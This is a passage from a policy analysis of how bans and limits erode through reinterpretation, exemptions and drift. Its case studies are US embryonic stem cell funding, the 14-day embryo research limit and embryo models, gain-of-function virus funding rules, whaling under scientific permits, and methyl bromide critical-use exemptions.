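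The yearly renewal of the amendment is some evidence that Congress accepted NIH's reading. Unlike with most laws, Congress had to pass this one again every year and could have reworded it each time. In 2001 a House report stated that the amendment should not limit research under Bush's policy. But the amendment is part of a bill that funds whole departments, and opponents of NIH's reading would have needed a majority to change the wording, which is the disadvantage that Galvin and Hacker describe. The policy that the 2001 report endorsed also had a cut-off date, which the 2009 guidelines removed. Congress renewed the wording after that, but silence in a spending bill is weaker evidence of approval than a vote on the question.

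If Congress meant the amendment only to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, NIH's reading was faithful, because the ban on funding the derivation of stem cells held. But the amendment lost much of its force, more in 2009 than in 2001, if Congress meant to keep taxpayers' money out of any field that depends on that destruction. Senator Roger Wicker, one of its sponsors, told a hearing in 2010 that any embryonic stem cell research should use "nontaxpayer funds", though his view does not establish what everyone who voted for the amendment intended.

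### Reinterpretation after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, and they need not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. The agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it consistently. The Court did not reopen earlier cases decided under *Chevron*, so its decision did not overturn the *Sherley* rulings.

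The decision makes a series of loosening reinterpretations harder to defend. An agency that moved from 5 to 25 per cent under the same words, as the Fed did, would now have to persuade a court that 25 per cent reflected the best reading, and its earlier figures would count against it. But the decision does not guarantee strict readings. Henderson and Brown both rejected deference and reached opposite results. An agency that reads an old rule more strictly, to cover a new technique, loses deference too. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term or set a number, and courts must respect that choice within its limits. A court can also correct a loose reading only if someone has standing to sue. Sherley and Deisher had standing because they wanted the same grants, not because they objected to the destruction of embryos.

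### The 14-day limit

Many countries that permit research on human embryos limit how long the embryos may be grown. A US government ethics board endorsed a limit of 14 days in 1979, and a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed the same one in 1984. Parliament wrote it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which bars UK researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks the beginning of the body's axis. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) calls the limit somewhat arbitrary, but it falls before the nervous system starts to form, at about the time an embryo can no longer split into twins.

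For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive in culture for much more than a week. Scientists first reported reaching the threshold in 2016, according to *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. In a 2026 briefing, the council reported that researchers were now destroying embryos at 14 days because the law required it. This drift runs in the opposite direction from that of the minimum wage, because new technology made the same wording more restrictive. Political support for the limit had formed while it prevented nothing scientists could do, and calls to relax it grew once it began to stop them.

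The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines funders, journals and regulators use, was the first to change its rule. The 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days, but the 2021 edition took this off the prohibited list. Clark and colleagues, who made up the working group on the question, report that most members favoured a longer limit. These members argued that a blanket ban could hold back research on development between the second and fourth weeks, about which little is known. Others replied that scientists had only just become able to study the second week and should first show the public what the existing compromise had achieved. The group agreed that a review committee could consider longer experiments where local law allowed them and the public broadly supported them.

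Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021), in *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research*, objected that the society had dropped the limit without proposing another. The three held differing views on the ethics of embryo research, so their objection was not simply opposition to the research. Critics also noted that the society had dropped a rule meant to reassure the public without consulting the public. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, acknowledged to Scientific American that it had not included public engagement. Still, the society had removed its prohibition openly, and it could not change national law. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this was displacement of a guideline rather than conversion.

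Other bodies have since proposed specific new limits. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). The UK's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended the same (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA said that only Parliament could change the limit. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days, long enough to study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Each project beyond 14 days would have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition.

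In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty of King's College London welcomed the proposal because it would let researchers observe the stages at which congenital conditions arise. The ethicist Anna Smajdor objected that the scientists who promised benefits to the public also stood to gain most directly. She also asked whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint, or only a symbol of what people would accept. The scientists' stake in the research is a serious objection to the evidence for loosening the rule, even though the Nuffield Council consulted widely and held a citizens' summit, because the public depends on scientists to tell it what the research could achieve. The proposal is still not an evasion, because Parliament would have to debate the new limit and vote on it.

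### Embryo models and the limits of a definition

Scientists can also get human stem cells to assemble themselves into structures that resemble early embryos. These stem-cell-based embryo models form without sperm or eggs, so a 14-day limit counted from fertilisation never applies to them, however closely they resemble embryos.

In 2021 the ISSCR decided not to apply the 14-day limit to embryo models, because most legislation does not treat them as embryos. It divided them into two classes. "Integrated" models, which include both the embryo-like part and its supporting tissues, needed full review and could grow only for as long as the experiment required. "Non-integrated" models, which imitate only some tissues or aspects of development, normally only had to be reported to the oversight body. Some scientists told *Scientific American* that they kept to 14 days anyway, because they were unsure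 what their colleagues expected.

The division lasted four years. PET's *Complexity without ethics* explains that some models scientists usually classed as non-integrated turned out to develop complex, advanced structures. In August 2025 the ISSCR's revised guidelines, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), abandoned the distinction and called for all three-dimensional models to have oversight, a scientific rationale and a defined endpoint. They kept the ban on placing a model in a human or animal womb, added one on growing a model outside the body to the point where it might survive, and ruled out experiments with no time limit. The ISSCR was able to catch up with the technique fairly quickly because it can revise its guidelines without legislation, although the guidelines have no legal force of their own.

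According to the Nuffield Council's 2026 briefing, embryo models still fall outside the UK's regulatory framework, and only a voluntary code of practice from 2024 governs them. In Australia, by contrast, a legal interpretation that treats the models as embryos has effectively halted the research.

New techniques opened a gap in both the American funding ban and the UK's 14-day limit. The American case is conversion, because NIH had to adopt a reading of the amendment that allowed grants before work on the newly isolated stem cells could receive federal money. The UK case is drift, because embryo models escaped the limit without any reinterpretation. The legal definition of an embryo did not cover them, and Parliament had not updated it. The Australian reading is also conversion, but it makes the old law more restrictive.

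Leaving embryo models out is arguably faithful to the 14-day limit. British law gives embryos a special status because of their potential, and nobody has shown that a model could develop into a baby. Clark and colleagues also see models as an ethical alternative to real embryos. But the case for calling this evasion grows stronger as the models improve. If the limit matters because it stops research before a nervous system begins to form, it should matter for a model that forms one. The Nuffield Council accepts that future models might even become able to feel pain, but still thinks that regulating them as embryos would be disproportionate. It proposes that Parliament define them separately, ban their use for reproduction and test more flexible forms of oversight. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson likewise suggests that binding rules for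 models need not copy those for embryos.

A definition based on how scientists make something is easy to apply but fails when they find another way to make it. The Dickey-Wicker definition is more durable because it covers an organism produced from human cells by "any other means", so an embryo model would escape it only by not being an organism. But the definition then depends on what counts as an organism, and Clark and colleagues dropped "organismal potential" as a test in 2021 partly because they found it hard to define. The drafters of a training pause face a similar choice in defining "model" and "training run". The search for a better test for embryo models continues. In September 2026, *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr 2026) presented an ethical framework from Naomi Moris and colleagues.

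## A research pause and its exceptions: US funding for gain-of-function virus studies since 2014

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017. Both policies depended on someone recognising that a project was covered, and the scientists who wanted to do the work and the agency that wanted to fund it were usually the first to judge.

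Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is routine, and the dispute is about a small part that could make a virus or other pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease in people.

### Why the government paused funding

In late 2011, two research groups were preparing to publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the United States had no general policy for such work. In January 2012, 39 scientists agreed to pause it for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The Department of Health and Human Services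 (HHS) then began requiring a special review before it would fund H5N1 studies of this kind.

The wider pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that the country's leading laboratories made serious mistakes. Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for anyone to weigh the risks and benefits accurately.

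### What the pause covered

On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would withhold new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. The pause covered funding from every federal agency but not private funding. Researchers could still test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because valuable research that could wait for the new policy did not qualify.

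In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped the affected contract work but was relying on scientists who already held grants to stop voluntarily. The pause covered any influenza virus, including ordinary seasonal strains. It did not cover computer models or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied. The government warned that the number could change. An NIH official gave the same rough figure to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, and the minutes from NSABB (2014) show that the count was still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2025) later wrote that the pause had "affected" 18 projects, treating a provisional list as a final count.

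Those 2014 documents were written too early to include a count of the exceptions, and Epstein's history gives no total. When the pause ended, only a handful of influenza and MERS studies from October 2014 were still waiting for a decision, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Most of the original 18 had apparently left the pause by then. Some may have received exceptions because an agency head found them urgent. Others may have left without one because NIH decided that the definition did not cover them, or because the scientist changed the experiment or finished the grant.

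The government had planned to finish its deliberations and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but it took three years and two months.

### The Wuhan grant

The best-known dispute over the pause concerned a study of the risk from bat coronaviruses, which continued. NIH was funding a research organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, to do the work, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 the NIH institute responsible for the grant, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), warned that some of the work appeared to fall under the pause and that it would not release the next year's money until it had decided, according to a letter published by the advocacy group Judicial Watch (2022). Grant managers and an internal NIH committee then concluded that the pause did not apply, as the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reported in *NIH committee green-lighted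 Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

NIH did add a condition. The laboratory was combining parts of different bat coronaviruses, and if any combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the laboratory had to stop the work and tell NIH. This was a reasonable way to handle an experiment with an uncertain result, but it relied on the researchers to report on themselves.

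The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) cites the Wuhan funding in presenting critics' argument that US policies never restricted the most dangerous experiments. NIH has replied that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have given rise to the virus that causes COVID-19, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin. But the pause could have failed here even if the pandemic had a natural origin, because the test is whether the work met the definition. The agency funding the work made that decision.

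At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required special review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights, because the rule's wording called for subjective judgement. That wording also gave officials wide discretion over which research needed review.

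### A broader list and a narrower test

NSABB spent much of the pause working out what should follow it. Its working group's draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not cover all of that subset. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) described those policies as partly overlapping and tied largely to particular pathogens and to federal money. NSABB proposed to define the risky research by what it was likely to produce, regardless of the pathogen it started with.

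The White House adopted most of this in guidance of January 2017. That December HHS issued its own version, the framework for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). NIH lifted the pause the same month in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). This was displacement, and the government had said from the start that a new policy would replace the pause. Departments that did not set up their own review remained under the pause.

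P3CO applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent. It was "enhanced" if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Unlike the pause, P3CO could apply to any pathogen, but its test was much narrower. The pause had covered any expected increase in harm or respiratory spread in mammals, while P3CO covered only experiments likely to produce a pathogen that could cause a human pandemic.

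The term was also easy to misread, because it suggests a pathogen that could already cause a pandemic and was then made worse. The definition required only that the final product be able to cause one. The H5N1 virus in the ferret studies, for example, did not spread between people before it was modified. Even *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, illustrates the review with pathogens that already have the potential to spread uncontrollably.

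NSABB had expected that surveillance and vaccine production would not usually need review, but it wanted review of any study that produced a pathogen with both high virulence and high transmissibility. The White House guidance instead exempted both activities outright. If vaccine developers made a virus more virulent and more transmissible, the result did not count as enhanced. The exemption depended on the purpose of the work, which does not affect how dangerous an accidental release would be.

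Projects that met the definition went to a review group in HHS, above the agency that wanted to fund them. Reviewers asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work as well, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. The White House guidance required a project to satisfy every criterion, but HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" the criteria, which could mean that trade-offs were allowed. Epstein does not know whether this wording affected any decision.

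### Four reviews in seven years

The review group could judge only research that was referred to it. According to GAO, a committee at NIAID decided whether grant proposals from outside scientists needed departmental review. If a proposal did, the applicants could go through the review, remove or change the work that required it, or submit a new proposal. For research in government laboratories, the laboratory's own review body made the referral.

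NIH referred four projects to the department between 2018 and 2024. The pause had frozen the first two, and the department approved both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. It funded the third, from 2019, without the parts that involved enhanced pathogens, and rejected the fourth in 2024. The department approved none of the four unchanged, which suggests that the reviews themselves were more than a formality.

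Epstein reports that the small number of referrals surprised people who had helped write the policy. It also fits poorly with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several respondents could have come from one institution, and some may have misunderstood the term, so the survey does not establish that dozens of projects escaped review. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Michael Imperiale said that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world, including a handful in the United States, did gain-of-function research of concern. If he is right, four referrals is still low but less surprising.

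In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying the proposals that needed review, and publish more about who reviewed them and how the reviewers applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one. In its 2026 report, GAO found that the HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risk generally matched federal biosafety guidance. But the agencies did not regularly publish the outcomes, or how many high-risk projects they supported, even when they already shared such information inside the government.

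NSABB reviewed the policy again and recommended in March 2023 that it cover pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible and virulent, instead of only those that were highly so. A test that required high virulence could have left out a virus like the one behind COVID-19, which was only modestly virulent but spread very easily and devastated much of the world. NSABB also recommended ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

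### From review to prohibition

The White House accepted much of this in a May 2024 policy that was due to take effect a year later. The table compares its terms with those of the two earlier rules.

| Rule | Pathogens covered | Expected result that brought a project in | Surveillance or vaccine work with that result | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm, or more respiratory spread, in mammals | Covered | By the agency head, if urgently necessary |
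| 2017 framework | Any | Enhanced pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Exempt | None |
| 2024 policy | Any | Enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely among people and cause moderate to severe disease | Covered | By the agency head in a declared emergency, for 180 days, renewable |

The 2024 policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase scientists had criticised because nobody knows the result of an experiment in advance. A result met the definition if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain. The policy widened the set of projects that needed review, but it removed one ground for rejecting them, the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this the most important of the old criteria, because without it a scientist can argue that the knowledge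 gained from an otherwise implausible virus might one day justify the risk of making it.

In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspend it elsewhere, and accept no requests for exceptions. NIAID staff listed projects that might meet the order's definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

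The new policy appeared in July 2026, fourteen months after the order. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling it the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that may make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It appears to cover all pathogens. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will assess any project that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose their federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. Privately funded research remains outside the policy unless Congress passes a law.

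Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance. In September, 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

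### Did the exceptions empty the rule?

The pause probably still had an effect despite its exception clause. It held up the kind of research that had started the controversy. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that he hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that NIH had approved before the pause and then put on hold.

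The original scope was also probably too wide. Gryphon Scientific, which NIH hired to assess the research, reported at a meeting recorded by NSABB (2016) that gain-of-function studies were then the only effective way to develop enough good seasonal flu vaccine. A pause that covered every influenza virus could delay this work for little gain in safety. But Gryphon also found that making bird flu viruses or coronaviruses more transmissible could significantly increase the risk of a pandemic, so a medical purpose did not by itself make a project safe. The exception clause required a project to be urgent rather than low-risk. If officials used it to release harmless projects, they were using an emergency provision to correct a definition that was too broad.

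At the same meeting, Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, objected that the assessment's account of the benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. He had a point, since all the researchers Gryphon had interviewed did gain-of-function work themselves, alongside safer alternatives. In his view, the government should fund the riskiest studies only if a disinterested party could make a highly compelling case for them. Fouchier answered that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant pathogens and that Gryphon had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. The absence of recorded infections offers some reassurance, but few laboratories did this work and a single escape could be catastrophic.

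The narrower definition and the referral process are a more plausible source of weakness than the exceptions. Critics can point to the four referrals, the survey and the Wuhan grant. Virologists can reply that dangerous projects are rare, and that a rule can work by discouraging them. If P3CO led an applicant to remove the risky part of a proposal before referral, the count would not include that success. The suspensions of 2025 support the virologists on one point, because when NIH's leaders stopped staff from narrowing the list, it included many projects that seem to pose little pandemic risk. Someone has to separate the dangerous projects from the rest, but that decision could be taken away from the funder without adopting the broadest possible definition. The 2026 policy gives the decision to an independent board, but still relies on scientists and universities to identify their own risky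 work first.

Records that the government should already hold could settle much of this. Agency heads had to put each exception to the pause in writing, so those documents would show whether they exempted research because it was urgent or because they disagreed with the pause's scope. NIAID's committee could disclose how many proposals it considered, how many it did not refer, and how many applicants changed their plans. Outside virologists and biosecurity experts could then classify a sample of the proposals without knowing what NIH had decided. If they would have referred many more, dangerous work escaped review because of the definition or the way people applied it. If they agreed with nearly all of NIH's decisions, the total of four reviews in seven years would suggest that few such experiments were proposed.

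## Who grants the exception: whaling permits and methyl bromide

Under the US rules on risky virus research, the agency that funded a project usually decided whether the rules covered it. With international bans, the similar question is whether a government can exempt itself. The ban on commercial whaling lets each state grant itself exceptions, while the ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, requires a state to ask all the other members for its most contested ones. Catches under self-granted whaling permits more than tripled between 1987 and 2005, whereas the methyl bromide exemptions that members approved soon began to shrink. The two bans also differ in other ways, so this contrast does not prove that who grants the exceptions explains the different outcomes.

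### The moratorium and the right to object

The preamble to the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling says the treaty aims to conserve whale stocks and "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (English text in Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). Catch limits are set in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can amend by a three-quarters majority of the member states voting. An amendment does not bind a state that objects in time.

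In 1982 the IWC set the limit for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but the limit is still zero. Raising it would take another three-quarters majority, so whaling states would find it very hard to remove a rule they could once have blocked.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia have kept theirs. Iceland had not objected, but it left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium. Eighteen governments protested the reservation, but Iceland has hunted commercially under it since 2006.

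The table adds up figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which includes whales that crews killed but lost and excludes accidental catches. Each Antarctic season counts towards the year it began. "Subsistence and other" is mostly hunting by aboriginal communities, for which the convention sets separate limits.

| Year | Under objection | Under reservation | Under scientific permit | By Japan after leaving | Subsistence and other | Total |
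|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 0 | 185 | – | 366 | 6,727 |
| 1992 | 0 | 0 | 425 | – | 196 | 621 |
| 2005 | 639 | 0 | 1,282 | – | 398 | 2,319 |
| 2014 | 736 | 161 | 196 | – | 399 | 1,492 |
| 2018 | 454 | 152 | 640 | – | 327 | 1,573 |
| 2022 | 581 | 148 | 0 | 270 | 391 | 1,390 |

In 1986 the states that had objected to the moratorium took 92% of the catch, so it hardly restrained anyone at first. Then the Soviet Union stopped its Antarctic hunt, although its objection left it free to continue, and Japan withdrew its objection. Nobody hunted under objection from 1988 to 1992, when the total catch was 91% lower than in 1986. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and scientific permits multiplied, but in 2022 the total was still 79% below its 1986 level.

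The moratorium accounts for only part of the decline in whaling. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* cites an IWC estimate that commercial whalers killed 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, an average of 29,000 a year, so whaling had already shrunk a great deal before the moratorium began. Some fleets might have stopped anyway because hunting was no longer profitable. But most of the remaining hunt ended within two years of the ban, which is very unlikely to have happened for unrelated reasons.

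### Permits that a state issues to itself

Article VIII of the convention lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit", and the convention's other rules do not apply to these whales. The government must show its plans to the IWC's Scientific Committee in advance, but the committee can only comment. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, which makes it lawful to sell the meat.

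Governments had little reason to use Article VIII for large hunts until the moratorium. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* reports that Japan killed 840 whales under permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. Iceland and South Korea issued permits in 1986, Japan in 1987 and Norway in 1988. Between 1987 and 2019, Japan killed 17,637 whales under its permits, more than 500 a year.

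Japan began its Antarctic programme, JARPA, in the season after it decided to withdraw its objection. According to the official summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), Japan first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It settled for about 300 minkes, and raised this to about 400 in 1995. In 2005 it started a second programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the first. JARPA II had no end date and aimed to kill 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. More than half of the whales killed worldwide in 2005 were killed under scientific permits.

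### What the court decided, and what Japan did next

Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in 2010, relying on declarations in which both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges agreed that a state may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but they held that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its lethal methods were reasonable given its own stated objectives. This meant the judges did not have to define science or rank research goals. They rejected Australia's four-part definition of research, which one of its expert witnesses had supplied. They also held that neither sales of meat nor officials' mixed motives would disqualify a programme. But a state could not fund its research by killing more whales than the research justified.

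The court found that JARPA II broadly involved research, but that Japan had not justified the scale of the killing. The target for minke whales was about twice that of the earlier programme, although the two programmes' objectives overlapped considerably. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted.

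The catches also fell far short of Japan's targets. In the first seven seasons the fleet killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in 2012/13 it killed only 103 minkes. Japan kept the targets but told the court that much smaller catches could still produce meaningful results. The judges took this as a sign that the targets were larger than the research required. By then Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II and could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

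The court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. It also held that the moratorium covers all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so a state cannot avoid the moratorium by calling its hunt neither scientific nor commercial. The court ruled, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the convention's procedure for submitting its plan for review. That procedure gave nobody else the power to refuse a permit.

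Four judges disagreed with the main ruling. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that evaluating a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job, and that the majority contradicted itself by accepting JARPA II as scientific research while denying that the permits were for research. Genuine research can still kill more animals than it needs, so the contradiction is less serious than it sounds. Because the committee could only comment, leaving the evaluation to it would have left the decision with Japan.

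Judge Owada pointed to a deeper dispute over whether changed attitudes to whales should affect how courts read a treaty written to manage a fishery. The answer also affects how much the permits weakened the moratorium. The permits weakened it considerably if the moratorium is meant to stop large-scale hunting for meat. They may have done little damage if it is meant to let whale populations recover, and Japan's plan stated that the catch would be too small to harm the stocks.

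Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season, but it returned a year later under new permits. In each of the next four seasons it killed between 333 and 335 whales there. This was far below JARPA II's targets but more than the fleet had caught in any of the four seasons before the judgment. The court had banned further permits only for JARPA II. It had declined to issue a general order against permits for unscientific whaling, because every member was already bound not to issue them and it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning.

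In 2016 the IWC adopted a resolution to improve its review of permits. Each government still issues its own permits, because Article VIII of the convention gives it that power and a resolution could not change the convention. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* wrongly reported that a standing IWC committee would now issue them. Nicolas Entrup, a consultant for the conservation group OceanCare, told the publication that the IWC could not enforce its decisions and depended on goodwill.

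Japan left the convention in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt, and resumed commercial whaling along its coast and in the north-west Pacific. Its total catch fell from 640 whales in 2018, when it was still a member and whaled under scientific permits, to 270 in 2022, when the moratorium no longer bound it.

### Methyl bromide and critical uses

Farmers used methyl bromide gas to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as tomatoes and strawberries. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, originally required developed countries to phase out the gas by 2010. In 1997 the treaty's parties moved the deadline up to 2005, with exemptions for "critical uses". Developing countries had until 2015.

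Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, the parties treat a use as critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. An alternative counts only if it is also acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local circumstances. Even for a critical use, the parties allow new production only if the government is limiting use and emissions, existing stocks cannot meet the need, and work on alternatives is under way.

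A government first nominates a use and a quantity for a particular year. The methyl bromide committee of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines each nomination and recommends how much to allow. The parties then decide together at a yearly meeting. Finally, the national regulator authorises the use and can allow less than the parties did. The United States submitted its nomination for 2009 two years ahead, in December 2006, according to the EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

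The outside panel assesses alternatives, stocks and efforts to reduce use, but the decision leaves the nominating government to determine whether a lack of methyl bromide would harm the market. The panel's independence also matters, because people who know enough about fumigation to judge it may have a stake in it. TEAP (2007), which evaluates that year's nominations, includes a section on disclosure of interest.

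According to the Ozone Secretariat, a state may also use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the secretariat. The panel and the parties review the case afterwards. The state grants this exception to itself, but the cap limits the damage if it misjudges the need.

### How the exemptions shrank

The exemptions were large at first. In March 2004 a special meeting granted them to 11 developed countries, Chemistry World reported, and more followed. The campaign group PAN North America puts the total for 2005 at 16,050 tonnes in sixteen countries. The United States received 9,500 tonnes, or 59% of the total. That was 37% of what it had used in 1991, its baseline year. By July 2005 the parties had approved 13,466 tonnes for 2006, including 8,075 tonnes (60%) for the United States. PAN complained that the exemptions had replaced the promised phase-out.

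American companies also held 9,974 tonnes of methyl bromide in storage in 2005, according to the EPA's *Other Regulatory Information*, slightly more than the whole US exemption for that year. The parties had agreed to allow new production only where stocks were insufficient, though they also had to bear in mind the needs of developing countries. Some of the stock may have been unsuitable or already promised to other buyers, but stocks this large suggest that the parties applied the condition leniently.

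For 2007, the US government requested 29% of its 1991 methyl bromide baseline, or about 7,400 tonnes. The parties authorised 6,749 tonnes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed 6,231 because more users had switched to alternatives, according to an announcement on SeedQuest. Together, the parties and the EPA cut the request by about 16%. For 2009, the government requested only 19.5% of the baseline, or about 5,000 tonnes.

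Most of this decline came from smaller requests, which the EPA attributed mainly to new alternatives. But an applicant that must justify its needs to other governments has a reason to ask for less, so the review may have reduced exemptions by more than the amounts it cut from requests. When the parties set exemptions for 2015 and 2016, they noted "significant reductions" in many countries' nominations (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXVI/6*). The process had not quite ended by May 2024, when the panel published recommendations on a further round of nominations (TEAP, *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations*, 2024).

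### The exemption for quarantine and shipping

The Montreal Protocol treats quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation differently from other uses. This fumigation kills pests in traded goods, either to keep the pests from spreading to other countries or to meet export rules. The treaty exempts it as a category, so a state needs no yearly approval for it and faces no limit on the total.

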